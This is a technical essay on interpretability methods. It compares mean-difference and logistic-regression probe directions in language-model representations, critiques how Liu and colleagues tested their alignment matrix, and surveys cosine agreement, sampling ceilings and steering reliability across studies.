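For each of the 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues computed the mean difference and trained a logistic regression probe on the same words. They scaled all the vectors to length one, then put the mean differences in the rows of one matrix and the probes' weight vectors in the columns of another. Multiplying the two gives the alignment matrix M. The cell in row i and column j holds the cosine similarity between the mean difference for concept i and the probe weights for concept j.

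The 27 diagonal cells compare the mean difference and probe weights for the same concept, while the other 702 compare them across different concepts. Both vectors come from representations the model computes when it processes the words, whereas Park and colleagues built their concept directions from unembedding vectors.

The description omits several details needed to repeat this test. The theory applies to the final layer, and Liu and colleagues say they used the final hidden layer to train sparse autoencoders. But they don't say which layer they used for the alignment matrix, or whether they took the vectors before or after the last normalization. They also don't say whether the model read each word alone or after a space, or which token they used when a word had several.

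They name scikit-learn's `LogisticRegression` as the classifier but give no settings for this experiment. The default is a penalty with C = 1, the value they give as the baseline in another experiment. In terms of the penalty λ‖w‖² added to the average loss, n examples give

λ = 1 / (2Cn).

At C = 1, λ is 0.0625 for the eight pronouns and about 0.0011 for the 456 German and Spanish words. The same setting therefore penalizes the pronoun probe 57 times as heavily.

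The default optimizer can also bring the two directions closer together. It starts with all weights at zero, which gives every word a probability of one half. When the classes are balanced, its first step therefore goes exactly along the mean difference. By default it stops after 100 iterations even if it hasn't reached the best weights, so anyone repeating the experiment should check that it has converged.

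In the experiment that compared autoencoder features with probe outputs, Liu and colleagues strengthened the penalty by lowering C from 1 to 0.001, and the correlations stayed stable. This doesn't show that the probes' directions would have been the same with a much weaker penalty, because a probe that already points along the mean difference at C = 1 won't change direction as the penalty grows. Computing the alignment matrix at values of C well above 1 would be a more useful check.

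### The reported match

The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models for studying how language models learn. Liu and colleagues used the versions with 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, as well as Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They later added Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, but didn't specify in the text which versions they used.

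They show the results as heat maps, in which each cell's color represents a cosine, and conclude that the product "approximates the identity matrix", which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The text gives no cosine for any concept and no average for any model size or family. It mentions a Frobenius norm as a measure of distance from the ideal result but gives no formula or values. The heat maps therefore support a claim about the overall pattern, but not a statement such as "the average diagonal cosine in Llama-2 is 0.9".

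A difference between model sizes would be hard to interpret even with exact numbers, because the match could improve with size merely because larger models have more dimensions. The smallest Pythia model in this group has 2,048 dimensions and the largest Llama-2 has 8,192. If the representations were random vectors with arbitrary labels, the approximation √(1 − n/D) from the earlier analysis would give a cosine of 0.88 for the German and Spanish words in the smaller model and 0.97 in the larger one. For a list of 50 pairs, it would give 0.98 and 0.99. Real representations vary less evenly, so their cosines would be different.

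Liu and colleagues also expected less of the off-diagonal cells than an identity matrix would require. They wrote that these values should be "less than 1", because the probe for one concept should not align with the direction of another. Any two unit vectors that don't point in exactly the same direction satisfy this condition. A cosine of 0.8 between the French-to-German mean difference and the French-to-Spanish probe would satisfy it, although an identity matrix would have a zero there.

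### Why the matrix cannot be the identity

The word lists themselves rule out an identity matrix. Let V be the average representation of verbs such as "accept", G that of "accepting" and S that of "accepts". If the lists use the same verbs, the mean differences for the three concepts that connect these forms satisfy

S − V = (G − V) + (S − G).

The step from the verb to the third person is the step from the verb to "-ing" plus the step from "-ing" to the third person. In an identity matrix, the verb-to-third-person probe would have a dot product of zero with each of the other two steps, and therefore with their sum. But that sum is the probe's own step, for which the diagonal requires a dot product of one. No set of probes can satisfy all three conditions, regardless of how they are trained. If the lists contain different verbs, the equation holds only approximately, but the directions will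 still overlap as long as the average verb is similar in each list.

The three steps form the sides of a triangle. If it is equilateral, with V at (0, 0), G at (1, 0) and S at (0.5, 0.87), the step from V to S has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two, and those two have a cosine of −0.5 with each other. Other triangles give different values, but at least one pair of steps always has a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, because the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and so at least one is no larger than 60 degrees.

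Including the past tense, there are four verb forms, and the first six concepts in the table are the lines connecting them. If the forms are equally far apart, they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so 12 of the 15 pairs of lines have a cosine with absolute value 0.5 and only 3 are perpendicular. French, German and Spanish form another triangle, and the English-to-French concept adds English as a fourth corner. The comparative and superlative concepts also overlap, because both start from the basic adjective.

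These overlaps make the distance from the identity a poor measure of the match. The usual Frobenius distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every cell. Suppose the forms within each of these three groups are equally far apart, all other concepts are perpendicular, and every probe points exactly along its own mean difference. The distance from the identity is then 3. If every probe were instead perpendicular to every mean difference, the matrix would be all zeros and the distance would be 5.2.

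The distance can even fall when the probes match the mean differences less well. Suppose the mean differences for the comparative and the superlative have a cosine of 0.5. If each probe matches its own mean difference exactly, the diagonal cells are 1, the other two cells are 0.5, and the distance for this two-by-two block is 0.71. If each probe is instead 30 degrees away from its own mean difference, it can be perpendicular to the other mean difference. The diagonal cells then fall to 0.87 and the other two to 0, so the distance drops to 0.19.

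A better test would compare M with the table of cosines between the mean differences. If every probe matches its own mean difference, the two tables are equal, even where concepts overlap. Any differences between the tables would show which probes point away from their own mean differences, and towards which other concepts.

The theory doesn't require the overlaps to be zero. Under the theory, verb form is a single concept with four values, and dividing it into six binary concepts creates the tetrahedron. Large off-diagonal values among the verb concepts would therefore not be evidence against the theory. The diagonal values test whether averaging and classifying find the same direction.

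### The shuffled-label control

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues computed the mean difference and trained the probe on the same words, which they recognized could inflate the diagonal. One of their controls was a permuted-label baseline, in which they trained the probes on shuffled labels and compared the result with the original alignment. As they describe it, they shuffled labels only for the probe and still computed the mean difference from the real labels.

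Such a baseline is low whether or not the original match is informative. In the earlier example with 100 random vectors, the mean difference and the probe had a cosine of 0.99 although the data contained no concept. Shuffling the labels for the probe alone would lower the cosine to roughly the correlation between the two sets of labels, typically about 0.1 in absolute value. The control therefore can't rule out that the mean difference and the probe agree by construction. It only shows that, as expected, a probe trained to make one distinction doesn't usually match the mean difference for an unrelated one.

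### What the split halves compare

For the split-half test, Liu and colleagues computed the mean difference from one half of the data and trained the probe on the other. They presumably divided each list of word pairs in two, although they write that they split "each word pair into two halves". Putting "actor" in one half and "actress" in the other would leave no pairs from which to compute a difference.

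Liu and colleagues report that the diagonal remained high across different random splits in all five Pythia models and all three Llama-2 models. Agreement that comes automatically from using the same words can't produce this result, so the split-half test is their main evidence that the match reflects something the pairs have in common.

The test is weaker evidence that averaging and classifying find the same direction. For a 50-pair list, the probe learns from half the pairs, which is only 50 words in at least 2,048 dimensions. If the data varied equally in all directions, the cosine between the probe's weights and the mean difference of the same half would be about 0.99. Comparing the probe with the mean difference of the other half would then be almost the same as comparing the two mean differences. That cosine would be high if the pairs shared a direction, even if a probe trained on many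 more examples would find a different one.

The length of the list would also affect the result. Suppose the difference vectors in a list are equally long and any two of them have a cosine of c. Each consists of a shared part and a part of its own, and averaging m of them reduces the squared length of the individual parts by a factor of m. The mean differences of two halves with m pairs each then have a cosine of

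mc / (1 + (m − 1)c).

If c is 0.2, this gives 0.33 for the pronouns (which have two pairs in each half), 0.86 for a list of 50 pairs, and 0.97 for German and Spanish. The values differ even though the pairs are equally consistent in all three lists. A pale cell for pronouns and a dark one for German and Spanish might therefore reflect only the number of pairs, which is 4 for pronouns and 228 for German and Spanish.

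One more comparison would separate the two explanations. A researcher could compute the mean difference on each half, then measure the cosine between the first half's mean difference and the second's, and between the first half's mean difference and the probe trained on the second half. If the two cosines are the same, there is no sign that the probe's direction differs from the mean difference. If the probe's cosine is lower, the probe may have learned a direction that separates the words better. Much longer lists would give training more opportunity to find such a direction. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, each half would need more than 1,024 pairs for the words to outnumber the dimensions.

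The halves may also share words. Fifty things are unlikely to have fifty different common colors, so "black" probably appears in several "thing → color" pairs, and a random split would often put it in both halves. Some of the examples used to train the probe would then also be used to compute the mean difference. Putting all pairs that share a word in the same half would prevent this.

Repeating the test with different random seeds shows whether the result depended on a lucky split. Each repeat uses the same model and the same word pairs, only in different combinations. For the four pronoun pairs, there are only six ways to choose which two go into the first half.

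### Held-out words and eight more concepts

Probe accuracy on new words can show that a list contains some concept. A probe trained on random labels would be right only about half the time on new words, even if it matched the mean difference of its training words almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues trained on 70% of the data and tested on the remaining 30%, three times for each concept in the five Pythia models. Most of the probes did well, but the one for pronouns was unstable. The accuracies are given only in bar charts.

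So most of the lists contain a difference that carries over to words the probe has not seen, though that difference might still be a word ending or a capital letter.

Most of the original concepts concern grammar or translation, so Liu and colleagues added eight others and ran the split-half test and the shuffled-label baseline on Pythia models. They give three examples: positive and negative words ("good" and "bad"), truth and falsity ("authentic" and "fake"), and toxic and neutral words ("dangerous" and "harmless"). They describe the new pairs as noisier, because it is hard to change only one concept, but report the same overall pattern. They again give no cosines in the text, nor the number of word pairs for each concept.

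The three examples each contrast an unfavorable word ("bad", "fake", "dangerous") with a favorable one ("good", "authentic", "harmless"). A general direction for favorable words could therefore produce high values on the diagonal for all three concepts. The off-diagonal cells would help to detect this, since the truth probe would then also align with the mean difference for sentiment.

The 27 concepts are also concepts of individual words. A model can distinguish "authentic" from "fake" without distinguishing a true statement from a false one, and a safety warning can contain the word "dangerous" without being toxic. A match on these concepts is therefore little evidence of how a model represents the truth of a sentence or the toxicity of a reply.

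### Which models count as independent

The test found the same result in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. How much each family adds to the evidence depends on what could have gone wrong in the others. The five Pythia models have almost the same design and were trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order. Their agreement makes it less likely that one model's size or random starting weights produced the result, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the match depends on that text.

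Llama-2 is a better comparison. Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens of different data, about 90% of it English according to Park and colleagues, and it uses a different tokenizer. It is still a transformer that learned to predict the next token, largely from the same kinds of public text. This makes it a reasonable test of a theory that is supposed to apply to all models that predict the next token. Llama-3 has a new tokenizer and much more training data but keeps most of Llama-2's design.

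The name DeepSeek-R1 covers models with different origins. DeepSeek built the full 671-billion-parameter model on its own base model. It also released six smaller "distilled" versions, made by further training existing Qwen models from Alibaba or Llama models from Meta on text generated by R1. The 8-billion-parameter version, for example, started as Llama 3.1, so comparing it with Llama-3 would largely mean testing related weights twice. A Qwen-based version would add a new model family, but that family would be Qwen rather than DeepSeek.

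Liu and colleagues probably used one of the distilled versions, judging by their hardware. They report running all experiments on a server with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, 160 gigabytes in total. Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and just fits. The full R1 needs about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it would have required extreme compression or moving parts of the model in and out of memory. Only the name of the checkpoint could settle the question, and until it is known, DeepSeek shouldn't count as a third independent family.

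The evidence from the newer models is also weaker because Liu and colleagues appear to have computed the mean difference and probe from the same words. They describe the Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 runs as following the original procedure, which did this, and they name only Pythia and Llama-2 models for the repeated split-half tests. A high diagonal in R1 may therefore result from using the same words for both, whichever checkpoint they used.

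Testing more model families doesn't solve a problem that comes from the method. Every model here has thousands of dimensions and is tested on at most a few hundred words per concept, so a probe will tend to stay close to the mean difference in all of them. Reusing the same word lists also repeats any confusion between German and capital letters.

An untrained model would be a more informative addition. EleutherAI published Pythia checkpoints from throughout training, including one from before the first training step. Running the experiment on that checkpoint would show how much alignment arises without any training on next-token prediction. The split-half diagonal might not be zero even there, because an untrained network gives similar representations to words that end in the same token.

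## How closely the two directions agree on sentences and behaviours

Many researchers look for directions for concepts beyond a word's gender or tense, such as whether a reply is honest or a request is harmful. The text then spans many tokens, and the researcher has to choose which tokens and which layer to read. For such concepts, published cosines between mean differences and probe weights range from about 0.2 to 0.99. The scaling of the data and the number of examples may explain more of this spread than differences between the concepts do.

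### From film reviews to dishonest replies

In an early comparison, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-2 small's representations of the adjectives in positive and negative reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." In the first layer, the mean difference and the weights of a logistic regression probe had a cosine similarity of 0.991. Directions found without labels were somewhat less similar. For example, the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean difference and 0.90 with the probe weights. Tigges and colleagues interpreted all of these as noisy approximations of one sentiment direction.

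This setup is closer to the word lists than it looks, because each token attends only to earlier tokens and every review starts with the same words, so the representation depends only on the adjective. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.991 but were not interchangeable. When GPT-4 judged the web-text tokens at the extreme ends of each direction, the labels were right for 89% of the tokens picked out by the probe and 80% of those picked out by the mean difference. That cosine corresponds to an angle of almost 8 degrees, which can matter if web text varies widely along the direction that separates the two vectors.

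Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, averaged the representations over all reply tokens. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The system prompt told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. For compassion, the model answered 50 emotionally difficult messages warmly or dismissively. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.98 for compassion and 0.80 for honesty in Qwen3.6-27B.

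Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower values for honesty to overlap between the two classes. This fits the earlier result that the examples hardest to classify influence a probe's direction most.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length in Qwen3-0.6B, using the last prompt token in all 28 layers. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.85. It was above 0.95 in the earliest layers and lowest near layer 15, where it stayed above 0.75.

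*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports much lower values. It trained 150 probes across 25 tasks, three layers and two models to separate internal states it calls "recovering" and "failed". It then compared the probe weights with their pattern, which is the weights multiplied by the covariance of the representations. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the mean difference (median cosine 0.99).

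| Study | Model | Contrast | Layers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | GPT-2 small | positive or negative adjective | first | 0.99 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | compassion | average | 0.99 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | compassion | average | 0.98 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | honesty | average | 0.94 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | honesty | average | 0.80 |
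| Nabi | Qwen3-0.6B | reasoning or recall | average of 28 | 0.85 |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* | Llama 3.1 8B | recovering or failed | three | 0.30 (pattern) |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* | Qwen 2.5 7B | recovering or failed | three | 0.23 (pattern) |

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* made a broader comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy. Its five directions are a mean difference and a logistic regression at the last token, the same two averaged over tokens, and a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. For deception, the model is told to be honest or deceptive and then given the start of a true fact. The probe reads only the tokens of the fact, which are the same in both cases. The high-stakes and sycophancy data had over 1,000 training examples per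 class.

The paper plots the cosines between the five directions without discussing their values, but its detection results show that some of the directions differ. It measures detection by the AUC, the probability that a direction scores a random example of the behaviour above a random example without it. Two parallel vectors rank all examples in the same order, so they have the same AUC. For high-stakes prompts read at the last token, the mean difference had an AUC of 0.885 and the logistic regression 0.968. For deception averaged over tokens, both had an AUC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, but on role-playing dialogues the mean difference had 0.654 and the logistic regression 0.706.

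### Standardization and very large entries

The low cosines in the table come from the only listed study that describes standardizing the representations before training the probe. After training, it divided each weight by the standard deviation of the corresponding entry in the representations to express the probe in the original units. This procedure can produce a low cosine even when the two methods agree perfectly.

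Suppose the probe has a strong penalty, or few examples in many dimensions. On standardized data, its weights then point nearly along the standardized mean difference. If dᵢ is entry i of the ordinary mean difference and σᵢ the standard deviation of that entry, the weights are proportional to dᵢ/σᵢ. Converting them back divides by σᵢ again, which gives

wᵢ ∝ dᵢ / σᵢ².

If the classes are the same number of standard deviations apart in every entry, the cosine between w and d is

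1 / √(average of σ² × average of 1/σ²).

If every entry has the same standard deviation, the cosine between the two directions is 1. If one entry in a thousand has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, the average of σ² rises to about 11 and the cosine falls to 0.30. In standardized coordinates, the two directions would still be identical.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* explains its low values differently, saying that a probe uses some entries only to cancel noise in others. The brain-recording examples showed that this can happen, but the 0.99 match between the pattern and the mean difference doesn't establish that it happened here. Even if the entries were uncorrelated, multiplying the weights by the covariance would undo the division by σᵢ² and return the mean difference. The cosine between the standardized weights and the standardized mean difference would help separate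 the two explanations, because it doesn't depend on the entries' units.

The study of safety-relevant behaviours also standardized its data and used a penalty of λ = 10. It does not specify whether the plotted cosines use the weights before or after conversion back to the original scale. With one large entry in a thousand, comparing the raw mean difference with unconverted weights would give a cosine of 0.33, while standardizing both would give 1.

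Residual streams often contain very large entries, which can make a cosine unstable, as Tsatsos (2026) shows in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He computed the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and in the DeepSeek-R1 model distilled from it. He then computed the cosine between the two models' mean differences eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 on raw representations. After he divided every entry by its standard deviation in the base model, they averaged 0.820, with a 95% interval of ±0.007.

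One entry is enough to produce such a range. Suppose two mean differences have length 1 and a cosine of 0.82 when that entry is left out. With the other entries unchanged, the full cosine is 0.99 if the entry is 5 in both vectors, and 0.61 if it is 1.5 in one and 0.2 in the other. Part of the range may also come from the layer, which Tsatsos chose separately for each group left out. These figures compare two models rather than two methods, but a single entry can also distort the comparison between a mean difference and a probe in the same model. A large entry in both can make them look alike, and if the probe gives almost no weight to an entry that is large in the mean difference, the two can look almost perpendicular.

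### Number of examples, layer and choice of text

The high cosines in the table may be due in large part to how the two directions are computed. For random vectors with arbitrary labels, the approximation √(1 − n/D) gives a cosine of 0.96 for 55 adjectives in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, 0.99 for the 100 honesty replies in Llama-3.3-70B's 8,192 and 0.78 for Nabi's 400 prompts in 1,024. The true baselines for real representations are probably lower, but without a measured baseline, a cosine of 0.94 for honesty isn't strong evidence. Nabi trained a probe on random labels and reports an accuracy of 49%, but the cosine between that probe and the mean difference for the same labels would be more useful here.

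Only two of these comparisons give much information about how the cosine varies across layers. In Nabi's model, Qwen3-0.6B, it was lowest around the middle layers, while Herbster and colleagues describe the two directions as close in every layer. A fixed penalty could also make the cosine vary with depth, so this dip need not reflect a change in how the model represents reasoning.

The comparison between honesty and compassion used the same models and the same method of finding directions, so the effect of the concept is easier to isolate. The cosine was lower for honesty in both models. The number of examples is unlikely to explain this, because the compassion data were collected with five pairs of system prompts, and more examples would normally weaken the built-in agreement.

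A supposed concept may also be mostly a difference in vocabulary. In Nabi's data, a classifier using only word counts distinguished reasoning from recall with 96% accuracy, so both the mean difference and the probe could reflect the wording of mathematics problems.

Changing the texts can affect the cosine more than changing the method. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed two mean differences for the same setting, one from contrasting examples and one from synthetic data. Their cosine was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Neither vector came from a probe, so the disagreement came from the data. If a study takes its mean difference from one dataset and its probe from another, a cosine near zero is little evidence that the two methods themselves disagree.

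### How well each direction reproduces itself

Computing a direction from new examples of the same kind also changes it. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this change in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They collected 100 pairs of messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. They used ten topics to choose a layer and repeatedly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, keeping all four pairs on a topic together. For each split, they computed a direction from each group and the cosine between the two directions, then averaged the cosines over many splits.

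The experiments used three Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama. For native texts read at the last token, repeated estimates of the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Agreement was lower in languages whose words the tokenizers split into more pieces, but three languages are too few to show that the splitting caused this. The languages also differ in their share of the models' training text.

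Probe weights were less reproducible than mean differences. Said and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the same groups with standardized inputs and C = 1, then converted the weights back to the original units. In E2B, self-agreement for English was 0.858 for the mean difference and 0.516 for the probe weights. The mean difference was more reproducible in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice for which they found a usable layer, and the 95% interval for the gap between the two methods excluded zero in 17 of them.

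This comparison somewhat favors the mean difference, because the layers were chosen where it was most reproducible and the probe's penalty was kept fixed. The change of units may also favor it. The converted probe weights emphasize entries with small variances, while large entries dominate the raw mean difference and can make it look stable.

A direction can be stable but track message length instead of the intended concept. Without a check for this, the selection procedure for AfroLlama in Yoruba would have picked a layer where the averaged representations gave a direction with a self-agreement of 0.943 and a cosine of 0.997 with the direction from short to long messages. Said and colleagues therefore accepted a layer only if the overlap with the length direction was below 0.15.

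Accuracy doesn't measure how reproducible a direction is, either. In E2B, a Yoruba probe classified 62.5% of new messages correctly at a layer where the mean difference had a self-agreement of only 0.10. Many different vectors can score somewhat above chance, so two samples can produce different vectors that both classify successfully.

### The ceiling set by sampling error

If neither direction fully reproduces itself, they can't be expected to match each other perfectly on separate data. Let the mean difference from one half of the topics be d + e₁ and that from the other half d + e₂, where d is the same in both and the e's are sampling errors. If the errors are equally long and perpendicular to d and to each other, the cosine between the two mean differences is

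r_d = ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + ‖e‖²).

Similarly, if the probe weights are w plus an error f, their self-agreement is

r_w = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² + ‖f‖²).

Now compare the mean difference from one half with the probe from the other. The errors drop out of the dot product but still make both vectors longer, so

observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_d × r_w).

This is the noise correction from the earlier discussion of split-half tests, solved for the observed value. For E2B in English, even if d and w point in the same direction, the expected measured cosine is only √(0.858 × 0.516) = 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees. Measuring 0.67 there would therefore not be evidence that the two methods find different directions.

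Said and colleagues published the self-agreements rather than the cosine between mean difference and probe. Applying the formula to their results for the last token gives these ceilings:

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.67 | 0.46 | undefined |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| AfroLlama | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The missing value is for a probe whose weights had a slightly negative cosine with themselves across halves.

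The ceiling assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent. Separate topics help, but the same three people wrote all the native messages in each language, and their habits could appear in both halves. The ceiling also assumes that the errors are spread over many dimensions, so that they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. A few very large entries would violate this. Also, d and w are averages over many possible samples of this size, so for a penalized probe trained on some 30 pairs, w may differ from the direction the same probe would learn from a million pairs. The formula can't correct for that difference.

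The ceiling also depends on sample size. Doubling the number of pairs halves the squared error of an average, which changes self-agreement from r to 2r/(1 + r), a formula known as the Spearman–Brown correction. For E2B in English, 0.858 becomes 0.92 and 0.516 becomes 0.68, so the ceiling for two separate samples of about 60 pairs rises to 0.79. The correction is less certain for probes, because their errors may not shrink like those of an average.

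Said and colleagues use the same correction to compare mean differences from different versions of a text, and they warn that the result is not a strict upper bound. When they translated native messages into English and back, the cosine between the original and back-translated directions exceeded the predicted value in all 15 comparisons. The back-translated messages came from the originals, so the errors were not independent.

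For the same reason, the ceiling doesn't apply when a researcher computes the mean difference and the probe from the same examples.

The ceiling is still useful for judging the low values in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*. That study trained every probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the least similar pair of the five had a median cosine of 0.82 for the weights and 0.99 for the mean difference. But any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their questions. If the errors behaved like those of an average, these cosines would fall to about 0.28 and 0.96 on separate questions. The ceiling would then be about 0.52, and the observed cosine of 0.30 between the two directions would correspond to a true cosine of roughly 0.58. Sampling error could therefore explain much of the gap between the directions, but not all of it.

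### Directions in two different models

Comparing directions across models is also difficult because the entries of a representation have no shared meaning from one model to the next. Entry 17 in a Llama model has no more to do with entry 17 in a Gemma model than with any other entry, and the vectors may have different numbers of entries. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, therefore run matched examples through both models and look for combinations of entries that vary together before making any comparison.

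A model trained further from an existing one starts with the same coordinates, which makes a direct comparison more reasonable. Tsatsos studied four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, each with two successors, a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and the developer's chat model. The entries still vary by different amounts in each model, so standardizing each model by its own standard deviations would put the two directions in different units. He therefore standardized both by the base model's standard deviations. At the layers he used, this choice changed the cosines by at most 0.013, while leaving out standardization had a much larger effect.

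He used the 450 prompts of XSTest, which pairs requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. The mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts in the distilled models.

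A probe trained on the base model nevertheless worked about as well on its successors. Its AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on another benchmark, OR-Bench. If the classes were round Gaussian clouds and the probe pointed along the old mean difference, rotating the mean difference by an angle θ would multiply the separation between the classes by cos θ. A 30-degree rotation would then lower an AUC of 0.93 to about 0.90. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles. One possible reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

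At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, so the result doesn't show that the probes detect harm itself. They may have transferred so well partly because both models represent alarming language in similar ways.

Nabi found a larger change when he compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version trained by reinforcement learning. The cosine between the mean differences before and after this training averaged 0.45, and the cosine between the probes was also 0.45. Retrained probes still separated reasoning from recall perfectly, but this is a weaker finding than if the original probes had done so. In a preliminary run with other models trained by reinforcement learning, Tsatsos found cosines of at least 0.999, so the amount of rotation evidently varies.

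Between the base model and Tsatsos's distilled models, probe weights changed more than mean differences did. The base and distilled models' probes had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 in the original units, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for the standardized mean differences. He doesn't interpret the lower cosines as a larger rotation, because he hadn't measured how much two probes trained on the same model would differ.

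## Whether the direction is shared by all pairs and changes the model's output

The cosine between a mean difference and a probe compares two summaries of a dataset. Two further claims need separate tests, because both can be false even when the cosine is 1. The first is that every pair in the dataset differs along the same direction, and the second is that the model uses this direction when it chooses its output. Researchers often take a close match to support both claims.

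### When the average fits no single pair

Suppose four contrast pairs have the difference vectors

(1, 3, 0), (1, −3, 0), (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3).

Their average is (1, 0, 0). Each vector has length √10, so its cosine with the average is 1/√10, or about 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. The cosine between (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0) is −0.8.

If the midpoint of every pair is at the origin, a penalized probe trained on the eight examples points exactly along (1, 0, 0), whatever the strength of the penalty, and classifies all eight correctly. Reversing the sign of the second entry in every example only swaps examples within each class, so a positive weight on that entry does no better than an equal negative one, and the best weight is zero. The same is true of the third entry. The probe's cosine with the mean difference is 1, although no pair's difference is close to that direction. Adding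 a fifth pair in which the concept has the opposite effect, with the difference (−1, 0, 0), would lower the accuracy to 80% and leave the cosine at 1.

A more direct measure is the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the mean difference d, averaged over the pairs. If all difference vectors have the same length L, this average has a simple form. The dot products of the difference vectors with d average to d · d, or ‖d‖², and dividing by both lengths gives

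average cosine = ‖d‖ / L.

The more the pairs' differences vary in direction, the more they cancel and the shorter their mean becomes. In the example, the mean difference has length 1, while each pair's difference has length 3.16.

This measure is above zero even when the pairs share no direction, because each pair is included in the average it is compared with. For n perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.5 for four, the number in the pronoun list. Leaving each pair out of the average it is compared with, as Park and colleagues did with unembedding vectors, removes this effect.

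A split-half test doesn't detect this kind of scatter. If the difference for each pair has a cosine of about 0.25 with the shared direction, the differences for any two pairs have a cosine of only about 0.06 with each other. By the split-half formula given earlier, the average differences from two sets of 250 such pairs would still have a cosine of 0.94.

### Agreement between pairs and steering in Llama 2

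Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether agreement between pairs predicts how well a mean difference steers the model. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. One question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For each question, they appended each of the two answers in turn, recorded the answer token's representation in layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and subtracted one representation from the other. They averaged 250 of these differences to get the steering vector.

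They then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much it raised the score of the answer that fits the behaviour relative to the score of the other answer. The average effect was positive, but for about a third of the questions the vector lowered this relative score. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way on datasets where the differences for individual pairs had a higher average cosine with the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of the same experiments, reports statistically significant rank correlations between this average and both measures.

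It can also be used to estimate how consistent the pairs were. In the most steerable datasets, the difference for a single pair was typically about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The lengths varied little within each dataset, so by the formula above the average cosines were roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical pair's difference was about 60 degrees from the shared direction, and only about a quarter of its squared length lay along that direction.

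Part of the scatter may come from the question format. If the fitting answer is "A" in half of the questions and "B" in the other half, the difference between the letters has opposite signs in the two halves' difference vectors. It cancels in the average but remains in each pair's vector, like the entries of 3 and −3 in the invented example.

Differences in the length of the steering vector would produce some correlation between agreement and effect size even if all the directions were equally good. Most of the experiments added the mean difference without rescaling it, and single differences were about equally long in all datasets. Datasets with scattered pairs therefore had shorter steering vectors, which steered the model less strongly. The correlation between agreement and the share of questions on which steering moved the output the wrong way is more informative, because shortening an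 already small steering vector changes the size of its effect but not its sign.

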